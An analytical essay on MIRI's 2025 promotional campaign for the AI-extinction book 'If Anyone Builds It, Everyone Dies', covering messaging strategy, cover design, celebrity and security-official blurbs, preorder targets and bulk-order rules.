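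The critic thought SB 1047 would still have reduced the risk of an AI takeover. A weak law is a useful first step for someone who thinks the danger is moderate and can be reduced in stages. Soares expects that everyone would still die under a weak law, so he saw the effect on public debate as most of what the bill could have achieved.

The drafter's view did shift a little in 2025. Soares had asked for advice on which endorsements of the book would impress people in Washington, and as the endorsements came in, the drafter told him they were "slightly breaking" the drafter's idea of where the Overton window was. But the drafter still wasn't sure that SB 1047 should have been bolder, since the success of bluntness in 2025 didn't show that it would have worked in 2023.

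Another reader had helped write a report, mostly in 2023, and had met strong resistance to printing the word "extinction", or even "AGI", the usual abbreviation for human-level AI. Pushing beyond a certain point had been counterproductive. The reader said that by 2025 whole government offices took the subject seriously, where previously there might have been one person. The critic of Soares's view on SB 1047 thought the change had come almost entirely from improvements in AI.

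Soares disagreed. He had suggested a book because of private meetings in Washington that went back to the summer of 2023, and he gave much of the credit for later changes to people who had spent two years making the case bluntly. His experience of 2023 and the report-writer's are compatible, since a staffer may listen in private to a warning that no office would print. But if better AI caused most of the later changes, the book's timing may have mattered more than the courage it took to write it.

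### The case for moderate language

Scott Alexander, who calls himself a boring moderate, described both camps in his review for Astral Codex Ten. While choosing AI projects to fund, he had asked MIRI why he should give it money when other groups had Harvard graduates or a famous scientist as spokesperson. MIRI answered that it had "moral clarity". The moderates, in his account, put the chance of AI turning against humanity at something like 5, 15 or 30%. They want to keep AI companies honest, help the more responsible ones stay competitive and learn how AI systems form goals, so that society is better prepared when the danger becomes clearer. Their cautious language keeps them on speaking terms with academia, industry and government.

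They need that access more than MIRI does. A researcher who wants to study a company's models, or an adviser who wants it to publish its safety tests, needs the company's cooperation. MIRI wants the companies to stop, so it has less to lose by offending them. There is reason to be wary of both camps because, as Alexander observed, each sincerely believes what it says and, by coincidence, also thinks its own message is better public relations.

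Soares accuses people of cowardice when they share his fears and hide them, so the charge doesn't apply to someone who sincerely thinks the risk is 15%. One reader, who disagreed with Soares about a good deal, suggested that people find the position they can state without embarrassment and state it plainly. This reader's own position was that the threat is real and society should do more about it. Another reader, arguing from the 25% view, said it would be dishonest simply to call for a stop, because some ways of stopping could make matters much worse. This reader compared such a call to leftists in Iran confidently demanding an end to the Shah's regime, when a great deal depended on how it ended.

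Mild proposals also have an ordinary political explanation. One reader pointed out that people who want to end most carbon emissions may still vote for solar subsidies. Some of their allies will support a weak measure without sharing the fear behind it. Soares's argument depends on listeners finding such mild proposals suspicious, but he offers little evidence that they do beyond his own impressions of Washington.

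The moderate strategy looks weaker where it relies on leading people gradually from familiar worries to extinction. An organiser at PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, used to believe in this approach and described trying it for about a year. The organiser expected people who joined over another issue to become concerned about extinction later, much as people who go vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. The organiser persuaded a Facebook group of 80,000 people called "Artists Against Generative AI" to share PauseAI's material, but got no response. Campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The organiser now thinks that extinction should be at the front of everything the group does. This is one person's experience, and nobody tried an extinction message on the same artists for comparison, but it is closer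 to a field test than anything in Soares's essay.

MIRI distrusts gradual persuasion on principle. A new member of its communications team explained in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* that the institute avoids strategies that depend on a series of reactions going as planned. The book launch did depend on such a series, from sales to publicity to politicians speaking publicly, but it opened with the same message that MIRI hoped people would eventually accept.

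Another of Soares's readers described a trade-off between two ways a campaign can fail. Campaigners can state their case boldly and lose the public argument, or they can gather impressive supporters but never get a public argument because no politician wants to go first. Boldness makes the first failure more likely and the second less likely. MIRI plainly faced the second problem in mid-2025, when its admirers in Congress were still silent, and this was a good reason to choose a title that would be hard to ignore.

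MIRI's boldness lost it some goodwill among people who might have helped. Greenblatt chose not to promote the book, mainly because he wasn't sure that making Yudkowsky and Soares more prominent would help the cause. Soares was asking people to be blunt about the danger, but some of his supporters took this as a call to speak bluntly about AI developers. In the comments on his essay, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that real courage meant calling them evil, and the thread moved on to comparisons with Nazis. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, who had preordered the book, replied that this gave no motivation to talk to people who held such views. Soares ruled that readers could discuss whether avoiding the word "evil" was a failure of courage, but he tried to steer them away from whether AI company employees deserved the label.

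### Subtitles and covers

The American subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, repeats the title's conclusion as if it were established and presents the book as an explanation. The British subtitle, *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*, presents the book as an argument for a policy position, so only the title mentions death. Penguin's British marketing is still blunt, claiming that superintelligent AI would be "a global suicide bomb". Comparing sales wouldn't show which subtitle worked better, because the two editions also had different covers, publicity and markets.

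The American cover set off a long argument among people who wanted the book to succeed. It has a white title and a dark grey subtitle on black, with a red glow around the words "kill us all". The first person to complain under Soares's announcement called it "slap-dash" and said they had at first taken the book for a self-published one. This was a serious worry because the campaign had accepted a four-month wait partly to get a respected publisher's name on the book. Others objected that the authors' names took up too much space, since most shoppers had never heard of either author, and that the glow made "kill us all" harder to read. One longtime follower of the subject said the cover would have put them off in a shop.

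A defender replied that a publisher as old as Little, Brown employs professionals who know how to sell books. The critics answered that big companies make baffling design decisions all the time. Some earlier bestsellers on frightening subjects had also used plain lettering with no picture, among them Madeleine Albright's *Fascism: A Warning* and Bill Gates's *How to Avoid a Climate Disaster*. But Albright and Gates were already famous, so their covers are weak evidence of what works for unknown authors. When a former graphic designer posted some alternatives, another reader warned that they made the book look like fiction, which would have been worse for a book whose authors wanted people to take it literally.

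Several people pointed out that the question was easy to test. One wanted comparisons between rival covers. Another suggested focus groups and said the design should appeal to people buying books in airports rather than to LessWrong users. Soares said that MIRI had tried the text on people who knew nothing about the subject. Neither MIRI nor the publisher released a similar test of the cover.

Some supporters bet on the outcome instead. *Yudkowsky & Soares change the book cover*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, combined two questions: whether the American cover would change and whether the book would make the New York Times list. In June 2025 traders gave a 52% chance to a new cover and a bestseller, 18% to a new cover without a bestseller, 15% to the existing cover and a bestseller, and 14% to the existing cover without one. The implied chance of a bestseller was about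 74% with a new cover (52/70) and about 52% with the existing one (15/29).

The American publisher kept its cover, and the British publisher made small changes to its own. In September, Manifold settled its prediction market on the book, counting it as a New York Times bestseller, so the cover evidently didn't keep it off the list. This is weak evidence of how the cover affected bookshop customers, because everyone who preordered had decided to buy the book before seeing it on a shelf.

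## Endorsements from celebrities, scientists and former security officials

MIRI needed blurbs, the short endorsements that publishers print on covers and use in advertising, mainly because a stranger who picks up a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may well suspect that cranks wrote it. Few shoppers had heard of Yudkowsky and Soares, and fewer could judge a claim about how AI systems acquire goals. Many more would recognise a former chairman of the Federal Reserve or respect a retired general's opinion, and praise from such people would suggest that the book was worth opening.

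The book's blunt title made each endorsement more valuable but also harder to get. One LessWrong reader pointed out that the same people endorsing a book called *Smarter Than Us* would have drawn much less attention. In MIRI's June 2025 announcement of the endorsements, its chief executive, Bourgon, wrote that he had expected few people to say publicly that they found the threat credible, especially by backing a book with that title. He now thought he had been too pessimistic.

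Many of the famous people who endorsed the book agreed only that it was worth reading, although their names under the words "Everyone Dies" look like agreement with the title.

### How MIRI collected the blurbs

When Soares announced the book in May, he already had blurbs from the British actor and writer Stephen Fry, the Wait But Why blogger Tim Urban, and the former Reddit chief executive Yishan Wong. He asked readers with famous friends to message him, and offered advance copies for friends who seemed promising. Endorsements that arrived before 30 May could go in or on the printed book, and later ones would still be useful on the website and in advertising. In June Bourgon asked for introductions to public figures, policy analysts and policymakers, but warned that MIRI could circulate only a limited number of advance copies.

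The blurb from Ben Bernanke, the Nobel laureate who chaired the Federal Reserve under Presidents Bush and Obama, came through a board-game group. One of the book's supporters grew up near Washington with an economist's son and still played games online with him every week. The supporter gave him an advance copy, and he liked it enough to recommend it to Bernanke. The supporter told the story on LessWrong to encourage others, since many people are about two introductions away from somebody important. Another reader suggested asking Bernanke to pass the book to Obama, but MIRI had already thought of that and it hadn't worked.

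This is roughly how publishers always get blurbs. Kathleen Schmidt explains in *We Need to Talk About Blurbs* that authors, agents and editors list useful names and approach them through their connections, or sometimes by cold email. Editors ask writers "who they know", according to The Bookseller's *To blurb or not to blurb* (2025), and the practice leads to accusations of nepotism when friends praise each other's books. That accusation doesn't fit Bernanke or the security officials very well. They weren't novelists who might want a blurb in return, and Bourgon was openly astonished that Bernanke had read the book.

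MIRI could still have stacked the list by approaching only people who were likely to agree. An employee answering questions under the June announcement said that, apart from some obvious allies, staff had mostly chosen people whose endorsements would help. The employee would have bet on George Church, Bruce Schneier, Bernanke, Jack Shanahan and Suzanne Spaulding coming away in disagreement. The employee was recalling this after the endorsements had come in, but named specific people, at least two of whom were known or self-declared sceptics.

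### What they actually endorsed

MIRI collected 23 endorsements on the web page *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and published six more on the day the book came out. Only one of the 29 describes human extinction as almost certain.

Among the entertainers' blurbs, Fry's is the most enthusiastic. He called the book the most important he had read for years and wanted to stand over every political and corporate leader until they had read it. He wrote that humanity was sleepwalking into disaster, and he praised the book's parables for making the engineering clear to ordinary readers. The actor Mark Ruffalo wrote that "unchecked superhuman AI poses an existential threat", which is close to the book's thesis but leaves room for AI that is kept in check. Alex Winter, an actor and director, called the warning persuasive. The musician Grimes wrote that people are living through the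 last period in which they are the dominant species.

The comedian and actor Patton Oswalt recommended the book but contradicted its main proposal. He called the book a "handy survival guide" and wrote that AI is coming and that it's "too late to stop it". The book argues that governments can still stop superintelligence and that nobody would survive if it were built.

None of these people is an authority on AI, but that may not have mattered much. When a LessWrong reader suggested asking the Pope for a blurb, another objected that endorsements from the well connected are no evidence that a book is right. The first replied that the blurb wouldn't be meant as evidence, and that Catholics who had never visited an obscure website might take an interest in the subject if the Pope did. Fry and Ruffalo could interest their own audiences in the same way.

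Among the scientists and academics, George Church, a Harvard geneticist who helped start the Human Genome Project, came closest to the book's position. He wrote that it shows "how we can and should prevent superhuman AI from killing us all", and he praised its account of the inventor of both leaded petrol and Freon. Bernanke was much more careful. In his two-sentence endorsement, he called the book a clear and compelling account of risks that highly advanced AI "could pose", and ended with "Recommended."

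Schneier, a leading expert on computer security, called it a sober book on "the very real risks of AI" and added that both sceptics and believers need to understand the argument. He didn't say which he was. Longtime readers of his blog were surprised to see his name, because he had mostly written about people misusing AI, for example to produce propaganda or flood public consultations with spam. One said they would have described him as scornful of worries about extinction, and nothing in the blurb shows that he had changed his mind.

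The most relevant scientific endorser was Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. MIRI first published his endorsement on release day, in a post that also included one from Joan Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Yale. Bengio has warned about AI for years, yet his blurb is among the mildest. He called the book a "thought-provoking scenario" of how AI's risks could transform the world, and did not mention extinction or halting AI development. Feigenbaum recommended it to anyone wanting to join the debate about "whether and how to regulate AI", which she evidently considered unsettled.

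Jon Wolfsthal, the senior nuclear security adviser in the Obama administration, wrote the only blurb that repeats the book's near-certainty, saying the authors "make a compelling case" that AI will almost certainly lead to human annihilation. He added that companies will keep pushing ahead unless governments recognise the risk and act together, so he also accepted the outline of the authors' policy.

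Fiona Hill, a former senior director at the White House National Security Council, called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "a serious book in every respect" and an eloquent plea to step back from self-annihilation. She presented the prediction as Yudkowsky and Soares's analysis. R.P. Eddy, who served on the same council under President Clinton, wrote "This is our warning" and told readers to "demand the guardrails". The word "guardrails" implies that development of superhuman AI would continue, but Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop it.

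Jack Shanahan, a retired three-star general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, which brought AI into every branch of the armed forces, disagreed with the book in his blurb. He wrote that he was "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction", but acknowledged that this might be a failure of imagination on his part. He still thought its proposals deserved serious consideration. MIRI published his doubt along with his praise, which was honest and probably good tactics, since readers who suspect that blurbs are flattery will trust one that includes an objection. Bourgon's contacts in Washington were surprised that Shanahan had provided a blurb at all.

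Suzanne Spaulding, who ran the agency now responsible for protecting American infrastructure from cyberattack, wrote that the issue "merits — really demands — our attention". In her next sentence, she told readers that they don't have to agree with the prediction or the prescriptions to find the book fascinating. MIRI prints only the first sentence on the front page of the book's website. Advertisers often shorten quotations, and the full text is on the praise page, but this cut can make her praise look like agreement with the book's argument.

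In June, Bourgon separately listed endorsements from people who she said were already on the record as worried about AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, called the book the most important of the decade and described the competition to build smarter-than-human machines as a "suicide race". Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and became lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, said he was 70% confident that each reader would one day grudgingly admit that everyone should have listened.

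Some endorsers encouraged debate about the book. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wanted everyone who cares about the future to read it and "debate its ideas". Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, asked readers to say what Yudkowsky and Soares "get wrong". Price also addressed the suspicion that warnings about AI are really advertising for it. He pointed out that the two don't come from the AI industry and were writing about the danger before the industry existed in its present form.

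Shanahan, Spaulding, Bernanke and Schneier all supported the book without endorsing the claim in its title. Shanahan and Spaulding stated their reservations, while Bernanke and Schneier did not give their own opinions.

### Who answered and who kept quiet

Soares knew readers would wonder how heavily MIRI had filtered the praise, and he described the responses in the June essay he wrote for MIRI to urge people to speak with courage.

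| People MIRI approached | Response, as Soares described it |
|---|---|
| Very famous people contacted by cold email, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey | Few replied |
| Media personalities | A whole tier said they don't really endorse books; many of them offered interviews |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined to comment; some praised the book privately |
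| People reached through distant acquaintances | Almost all thought the issue important, and most gave a solid endorsement |
| National security professionals, about seven | Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time |

Soares gave numbers only for the last group. MIRI had tried to keep a table of every approach, but it "quickly devolved into chaos". He couldn't recall a long shot through an acquaintance that had failed, though he admitted there were probably a few he wasn't thinking of. People tend to remember replies, such as Ben Bernanke's, better than unanswered emails.

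The 29 endorsements on the praise page are hard to interpret without knowing how many people were asked. They would represent half of 58 readers but only one in twenty of 580. The number of readers was probably closer to 58, because advance copies were scarce and an employee said that MIRI hadn't sent out very many. The employee acknowledged that some people who never replied might have read the book and disliked it.

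Who stayed silent is more informative than who endorsed the book. People who work in AI were best placed to judge the argument, and most of them said nothing. Some may have disagreed with it, and others had to consider how their employers would react. Elected officials would have had to defend an endorsement to voters and colleagues. The people who did speak up risked less. All the security officials whom Bourgon presented in June had left government, and an actor or a retired economist can recommend the book without losing a job.

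### What seven replies can show

Soares saw these responses as "pretty solid evidence" that people are ready to hear about AI danger from someone who speaks bluntly and with courage. His best results came from people in national security, with five strong endorsements out of seven.

Suppose first that MIRI had picked the seven at random from everyone in that profession. The share who praised the book is p = 5/7, or 71%. With a sample of n = 7, a standard method for small samples, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true shares that would be reasonably compatible with this result:

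centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% confidence interval (z = 1.96) is centred on 64%, with a half-width of 28 percentage points. On the numbers alone, anywhere from about 36% to 92% of security professionals might have praised the book.

That range is wide but still informative. Soares said the response was much stronger than he had expected. If only 30% of such people would praise the book, the chance that at least five out of seven would do so is about 3%. Anyone who had assumed the security world would laugh at the idea should now be less sure of that.

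The larger difficulty is that the five may have praised the book without agreeing with it. Soares named only Shanahan, whose statement he counted as the qualified one. Spaulding is almost certainly among the five, since MIRI had published her blurb by then, but she had told readers that they didn't need to accept the predictions. Excluding her, at most four of the seven security professionals agreed with the book, and the interval for four out of seven is 25% to 84%.

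MIRI also chose people whose names would help and whom it could reach, so they were not a random sample. Someone who agrees to read a manuscript about the end of the world is probably more open to the idea than a colleague who doesn't answer. Soares suspected that the seventh person was politely declining by citing a lack of time. Politeness can also lead someone who is lukewarm about a book to praise it highly, particularly when the request comes through a friend. A blurb takes only a few sentences, and it doesn't commit the writer to supporting a treaty or answering hostile questions on television.

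LessWrong readers who debated the blurbs mostly agreed that they were poor evidence that the book is right. One contrasted them with job references, which come from a handful of former managers who know the candidate's work. An author, the reader argued, can send a manuscript to a very long list of people who aren't especially qualified to judge it and print whatever endorsements come back. A defender of the blurbs replied that many people in AI safety had tried for years to get similar endorsements for their own projects and failed. On that view, the blurbs were interesting because they showed that prominent people were willing to be publicly associated with the idea at all.

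That is a better argument than the one based on seven replies, but it doesn't show that opinion had shifted. The supporter whose friend had reached Bernanke guessed that the book would have received roughly the same blurbs in 2021, and perhaps even in 2016, because it was persuasive to a general audience. If so, the earlier projects lacked a good book. Soares would still be right that outsiders respond well to a blunt case, but wrong to treat 2025 as a special moment for making one.

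Better evidence about how newcomers respond came from a March 2026 event on the book at Harvard, which included a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared 89 people's answers before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised them.

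The attendees had chosen to come and were already more worried than the general public. A survey taken at the event also can't show whether the effect lasted. But it counted everyone who filled in both forms, including those who were unmoved, whereas blurbs leave out such people. The split between newcomers and experts also resembles Soares's table, in which people with no background in AI were enthusiastic and people who work in it kept quiet.

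### Bannon, Goldberg and the members of Congress

After publication, the book drew praise from an unlikely mix of public figures. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, hosted the authors on his programme *War Room* in the week of release. In a Bluesky post, MIRI (2025) quoted him calling the book "a must read for every person in this nation". In mid-October the actor Whoopi Goldberg recommended it on the talk show *The View*. MIRI also publicised an interview in which the film director Kathryn Bigelow mentioned that she was reading the book, though this was not an endorsement.

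In its December fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) presented the endorsements as an extremely wide mix, "from Whoopi Goldberg to Matt Yglesias to Steve Bannon". The mix was useful for a subject not yet associated with either American party, because a voter who distrusts Bannon might listen to Goldberg, or vice versa. It adds almost no evidence about the book's argument, since talk-show hosts routinely praise books as part of their job and Bannon was introducing his own guests.

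Before publication, politicians had praised the book only in private, which Soares reported with the words "for whatever that's worth". They may have just been polite, or afraid of looking silly in public. They may also have had mixed views of the book. Somebody working on the campaign wrote on LessWrong that some people with established views on AI had found it compelling but not wholly convincing, and didn't want to say so publicly. A member of Congress who felt the same way would have had to write a qualified endorsement like Shanahan's, and few politicians want to put their name to such a statement about human extinction.

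By December 2025, several members had told MIRI that the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, again without being named. The first clear public gesture came in January, when Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy at a congressional hearing, as MIRI (2026) reported in its newsletter. Sherman recommended the book and complained that the AI companies weren't focused on the problem it raises. His concern predated the book. In a 2007 speech, he had described engineered intelligence as potentially more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons.

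Many others have since spoken about AI risk. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the incoming Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Anthropic's model Claude did the first round of grading, and Amram then checked nearly all the senators but checked the House less thoroughly. The totals show that such statements are no longer unusual for politicians, which makes it more believable that some of the private praise in 2025 was sincere. But they don't show that the endorsements emboldened anybody. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, linked the alarm of September 2026, a year after the book came out, to warnings from insiders at Anthropic.

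### Whether blurbs sell books

MIRI put a lot of work into the blurbs at a time when part of the publishing industry was giving up on them. In early 2025 Sean Manning, the publisher of Simon & Schuster's flagship imprint, argued in *Why Simon & Schuster's Flagship Imprint Won't Require Blurbs Anymore* that collecting them wastes everyone's time and rewards "connections over talent". He had looked through the imprint's history and found that *Catch-22*, *All the President's Men* and many of its other great successes had no blurbs on their first printings. Several recent bestsellers had none either. Books can succeed without blurbs, but nobody knows how many more copies these might have sold with them.

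In the New York Times report *Do blurbs matter in book sales?* (2025), reprinted in the Oman Observer, Manning conceded that "there's no metric to tell" whether blurbs have ever worked. The reporter asked 20 customers at a New Jersey bookshop about blurbs, and 18 didn't know what the word meant, though praise on a cover might still have influenced them. One reader said she looked at the summary instead. A bookseller in Minneapolis thought that customers mostly ignore blurbs, but she had sold books because shoppers saw that the novelist Ann Patchett, whom they trusted, liked them.

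Praise in a blurb is so common that it tells readers little by itself. The study *You can tell a book by its cover* found praise in more than 95% of the blurbs it analysed. In Utrecht University's *The sense and nonsense of ‘blurbs’*, the researcher Strikwerda reported that three quarters of blurbs had no real content and could have gone on any cover. Strikwerda thought a good blurb tells readers something about the book and comes from a reliable source who can be assumed to have read it.

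MIRI's best blurbs do well by that standard. Wolfsthal's gives the argument and the policy. In his, Shanahan, a general who ran military AI programmes, disagrees with the forecast but takes the proposals seriously. Oswalt's line about a survival guide and Eddy's "Read today. Circulate tomorrow." are less informative. Doubts about blurbs in general also come mostly from fiction and literary non-fiction, where shoppers don't first ask whether the author is mad. Blurbs probably help more than usual when a book has an alarming title and two unknown authors, although nobody has measured that. MIRI could have measured it cheaply by showing the endorsements to half the visitors to its website and comparing how many in each half ordered the book.

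Publicists also sometimes put blurbs in their pitches to the press, according to Schmidt, a publicist who is convinced that blurbs don't sell books to readers. In *Let's Talk About Blurbs...Again*, Schmidt acknowledges that booksellers value blurbs when choosing which books to order. Shops order before customers see the book, so Bernanke's name could have helped get it onto the shelves even if no shopper read the back cover.

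## The preorder drive

From the day it announced *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI asked its supporters to preorder the book, up to four months before its release, to show shops that there was demand for it. Shops consider such demand when deciding how many copies of a new book to stock.

### What an early order does

Compilers of bestseller lists add all of a book's preorders to its first-week sales, so an order placed in May counts in September. Soares told LessWrong readers that this total decides a book's place on the list, which has a big effect on how many people read it.

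Soares posted his announcement on 14 May, and the book came out 125 days later, or just under 18 weeks. If 10,000 people had ordered it at a steady rate over that time, the weekly figure would have been:

10,000 ÷ 17.9 ≈ 560

A book that sells 560 copies a week is nowhere near a national bestseller list, but it has a good chance of making one if all 10,000 sales count in one week. Sales are then weaker in the second week, since people who preordered a copy won't usually buy another, and the book needs new readers to stay on the list.

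Early preorders also affect how many copies the publisher prints. Soares explained that a bigger printing gives publishers and retailers more stock, so they promote the book more and display it more prominently. Preorders from LessWrong regulars could therefore help strangers find the book in shops, but only if they arrived before the printings, the first of which was due in mid-June and the second in mid-July. If orders came in at a steady rate, about 2,600 of the 10,000 would have arrived before the first printing and about 5,000 before the second. The rest would have helped with the bestseller lists but come too late to affect either printing.

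When readers asked which version to order, Soares said he had heard that hardcovers count for a little more than e-books, but he mostly recommended buying whichever version they wanted. Someone else had never heard that hardcovers count for more on the lists, but thought they helped with printing because they were better evidence of demand for printed copies. Another reader had seen claims that preorders hurt a book's Amazon ranking, which supposedly rewards sales after launch. The reply was that MIRI and the publisher had both looked into this and wanted people to buy the book whenever they thought of it, "the sooner, the better". This was sensible advice, since people who wait until September may forget.

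### The targets

In its announcement, MIRI gave supporters three numbers to aim for.

| Preorders by 16 September | Average per week | What MIRI expected |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 560 | A place on the bestseller list would be likely |
| 20,000 | 1,100 | A place would be almost certain |
| 50,000 | 2,800 | The book would astonish the publishing industry |

Soares was more careful on LessWrong. He wrote that "we're told" 10,000 preorders gave a good chance of making the bestseller list, depending on the competition, and that 20,000 would be a big deal. A book's rank depends on what else people buy that week, so no number of preorders guarantees it a place.

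All of these numbers are well below the sales of the biggest bestsellers. Rebecca Yarros's fantasy novel *Onyx Storm* sold about 1.3 million copies in its first week at the American shops that report to BookScan, according to Publishers Weekly's *First Week Sales of Onyx Storm Top One Million* (2025). In the same week, Mel Robbins's self-help book *The Let Them Theory* sold nearly 95,000 copies, almost twice MIRI's most ambitious target.

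Books about AI risk sell on a much smaller scale. A trader on Manifold's *How many copies of Yudkowsky and Soares' book will be sold* estimated that two of the best-known, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, each sold 50,000 to 100,000 copies in their first year. If that is right, MIRI's top target required matching either book's first-year sales before publication day. The target of 10,000 was much more realistic, and Soares stressed that it was small enough for each order to make a difference.

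### Asking the community

MIRI thought the community of "friends and allies" it had spent twenty years building gave it an advantage that few authors have. In his announcement, Bensinger asked them to "shock the world with preorders" and welcomed "crazy schemes" to make the book spread.

MIRI did not write the book for most of these people. Soares admitted that it wouldn't shock anyone who had followed his and Yudkowsky's work, though he thought it explained some of their arguments better than before. Many supporters ordered it to help. The first commenter under his post called a preorder a very cheap way to buy a little influence over the future. Another reader had spent six months contacting politicians as an AI safety volunteer. Some of the politicians had said they couldn't get anywhere with their colleagues without visible public support, and the volunteer ordered the book believing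 that a professionally published one would help answer them.

The appeals continued all summer, but only the early ones could affect the print run.

| When | Appeal or event | Printings it could still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | MIRI's announcement and Soares's LessWrong post | Both |
| By mid-June | Soares's question-and-answer session at LessOnline | Both |
| 18 June | Bourgon's post presenting the endorsements | Second |
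| Early July | A recommendation on Astral Codex Ten | Second |
| 10 August | Online conversation between Soares and Tim Urban | Neither |
| Mid-August | A MIRI employee's post on the Effective Altruism Forum | Neither |
| September | Online session with Yudkowsky and Soares | Neither |

Each writer tailored the request to the audience. In the July links on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander told readers who "support the cause" that preorders help create buzz and catch booksellers' interest. He passed on another message from the book's team in an open thread later that summer, and his review, published while the book was still on preorder, linked to a place to buy it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, an employee who had not worked on the book wrote *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The post began with the book's quality and endorsements before explaining that preorders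 help with the bestseller lists and that American ones count the most.

Preorders from outside the United States were still sales, but most could do little to get the book onto an American bestseller list. This was a disadvantage for a community spread around the world. LessWrong readers reported ordering from Britain and Germany, and one was puzzled that Barnes & Noble would ship to San Marino and the Vatican but not to Italy. Australians couldn't buy the e-book at first, and a student in India asked for a lower price.

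Events gave people a reason to buy early. Soares's session at LessOnline, a conference for writers and readers connected with LessWrong, was open only to people who had preordered. In its July newsletter, MIRI offered buyers two more events, both online: a conversation between Soares and Urban, followed by questions, and a session with both authors. The LessWrong user yams posted a reminder in *yams's Shortform* two days before the August event. These events required little from MIRI beyond the authors' time, and they suited people who already wanted to question Yudkowsky and Soares better than people who had heard of neither.

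Soares also hoped that supporters would recruit other buyers. He suggested that summer was a good time to tell friends and family what they thought about AI, especially any who might preorder a book in June. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post had hesitated to raise the danger with their parents, but used the preorder as an occasion to do so. The parents were more receptive than the commenter had expected and ordered the book too.

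Others found these conversations harder. One LessWrong reader complained that people often hear the argument, say "That's neat", and move on to the weather. Another had told their father that they didn't expect anyone to survive the next couple of decades, and later that they weren't saving for retirement, which horrified him far more. People who react like this probably won't preorder a book about extinction, so the drive depended heavily on supporters who were already convinced.

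### The design competition

MIRI also asked supporters to design advertisements. It set out the terms in *IABIED* (2025), titled with supporters' usual abbreviation for the book. MIRI offered up to four prizes of $1,000 for work such as a billboard in San Francisco, posters in the New York or Washington subways, or a useful extra like a T-shirt or a book trailer. Smaller contributions might earn $200. Entries closed on 10 August, and the judges were to name any winners within a week. MIRI said a good design was worth far more than the prize, which it described as a thank-you to people donating their skills.

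In May, a LessWrong reader offered to help with online advertisements and was told that MIRI had a campaign planned, professional publicists to work with and "a healthy budget". The reader had rightly pointed out that MIRI could keep advertising after an ordinary publisher would stop. An ordinary publisher stops when another advertisement would cost more than it earns, but MIRI wanted readers more than profits.

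A competition among supporters was likely to produce designs that appealed to supporters. When the entries were discussed on LessWrong, one commenter thought a design looked like an advertisement for a film or television series and might attract people who weren't interested in a book. The commenter also warned that another design relied on "this is not a metaphor", a phrase familiar in the LessWrong community that would mean little to anyone else. Some readers had seen the same risk in the book's American cover, that people who already knew the subject would misjudge what strangers needed to see.

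In *AI #134*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported seeing one of the subway advertisements on his way home from the airport in the week of publication. MIRI has not said how many sales the advertisements produced, and subway posters are difficult to connect with online orders.

### How many copies one supporter could buy

Within days of the announcement, one LessWrong reader ordered ten copies to give away, calling it the most cost-effective way to help that they had seen in a long time. Another reader pointed to a footnote in Soares's post, which then read "Bulk preorders don't count, and in fact hurt." The buyer replied that they would cancel the order.

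Soares later removed the words about hurting, so the revised footnote said only that bestseller-list compilers distinguish bulk preorders and discount them. Readers were still unsure what counted as a bulk order. One shared an Amazon account with several relatives who each wanted a copy, and asked whether they needed separate orders, addresses, accounts or websites. Another guessed that a few copies for friends would be fine, but acknowledged that list compilers are probably secretive on purpose.

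In June, MIRI acknowledged that the warning had "worried some people unduly". It now said that, as far as it understood, orders of 5 to 10 copies were generally fine, and that extra copies for interested friends and family could be a big help. It thought buying books purely to inflate the figures was a bad idea, and it didn't want copies to end up in dumpsters or under computer monitors. Anyone who needed many copies for an event could write to MIRI, which would direct them to the proper channels. The August post on the Effective Altruism Forum repeated the advice and gave orders of more than 50 copies as an example of what might count against the book.

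The original footnote probably lost MIRI some sales, since at least one person who wanted ten copies for people who would read them decided to cancel. But a loose rule would have been riskier, because if hundreds of supporters had bought books in bulk to raise the ranking, list compilers might have discounted those sales or flagged the book. The press could also have run an embarrassing story about a campaign that depended on being taken seriously.

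MIRI's rule also differed from the compilers'. MIRI cared whether somebody would use each copy, but a compiler sees only the pattern of orders. Mox, a community space in San Francisco, preordered 50 copies for a book signing with Soares, according to a comment under *What are we doing about the MIRI book inbound?*. Readers were waiting for those copies, yet a compiler might still discount the order, while fifty supporters who each bought one copy and never opened it would have looked like ordinary customers.

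### Organised support or gaming the list

Some people thought the drive was a way of gaming the bestseller list. On Manifold's *Will Yudkowsky and Soares' book get on the NYT bestseller list* (2025), a trader asked why others thought this book so much more likely to succeed than similar ones. Another cited a "coordinated effort by rationalists to manipulate the bestseller list", rationalists being the community around LessWrong. A third thought that 10,000 first-week sales would be enough and that there were at least twice that many rationalists. If so, MIRI could have reached its first target through sales to rationalists alone.

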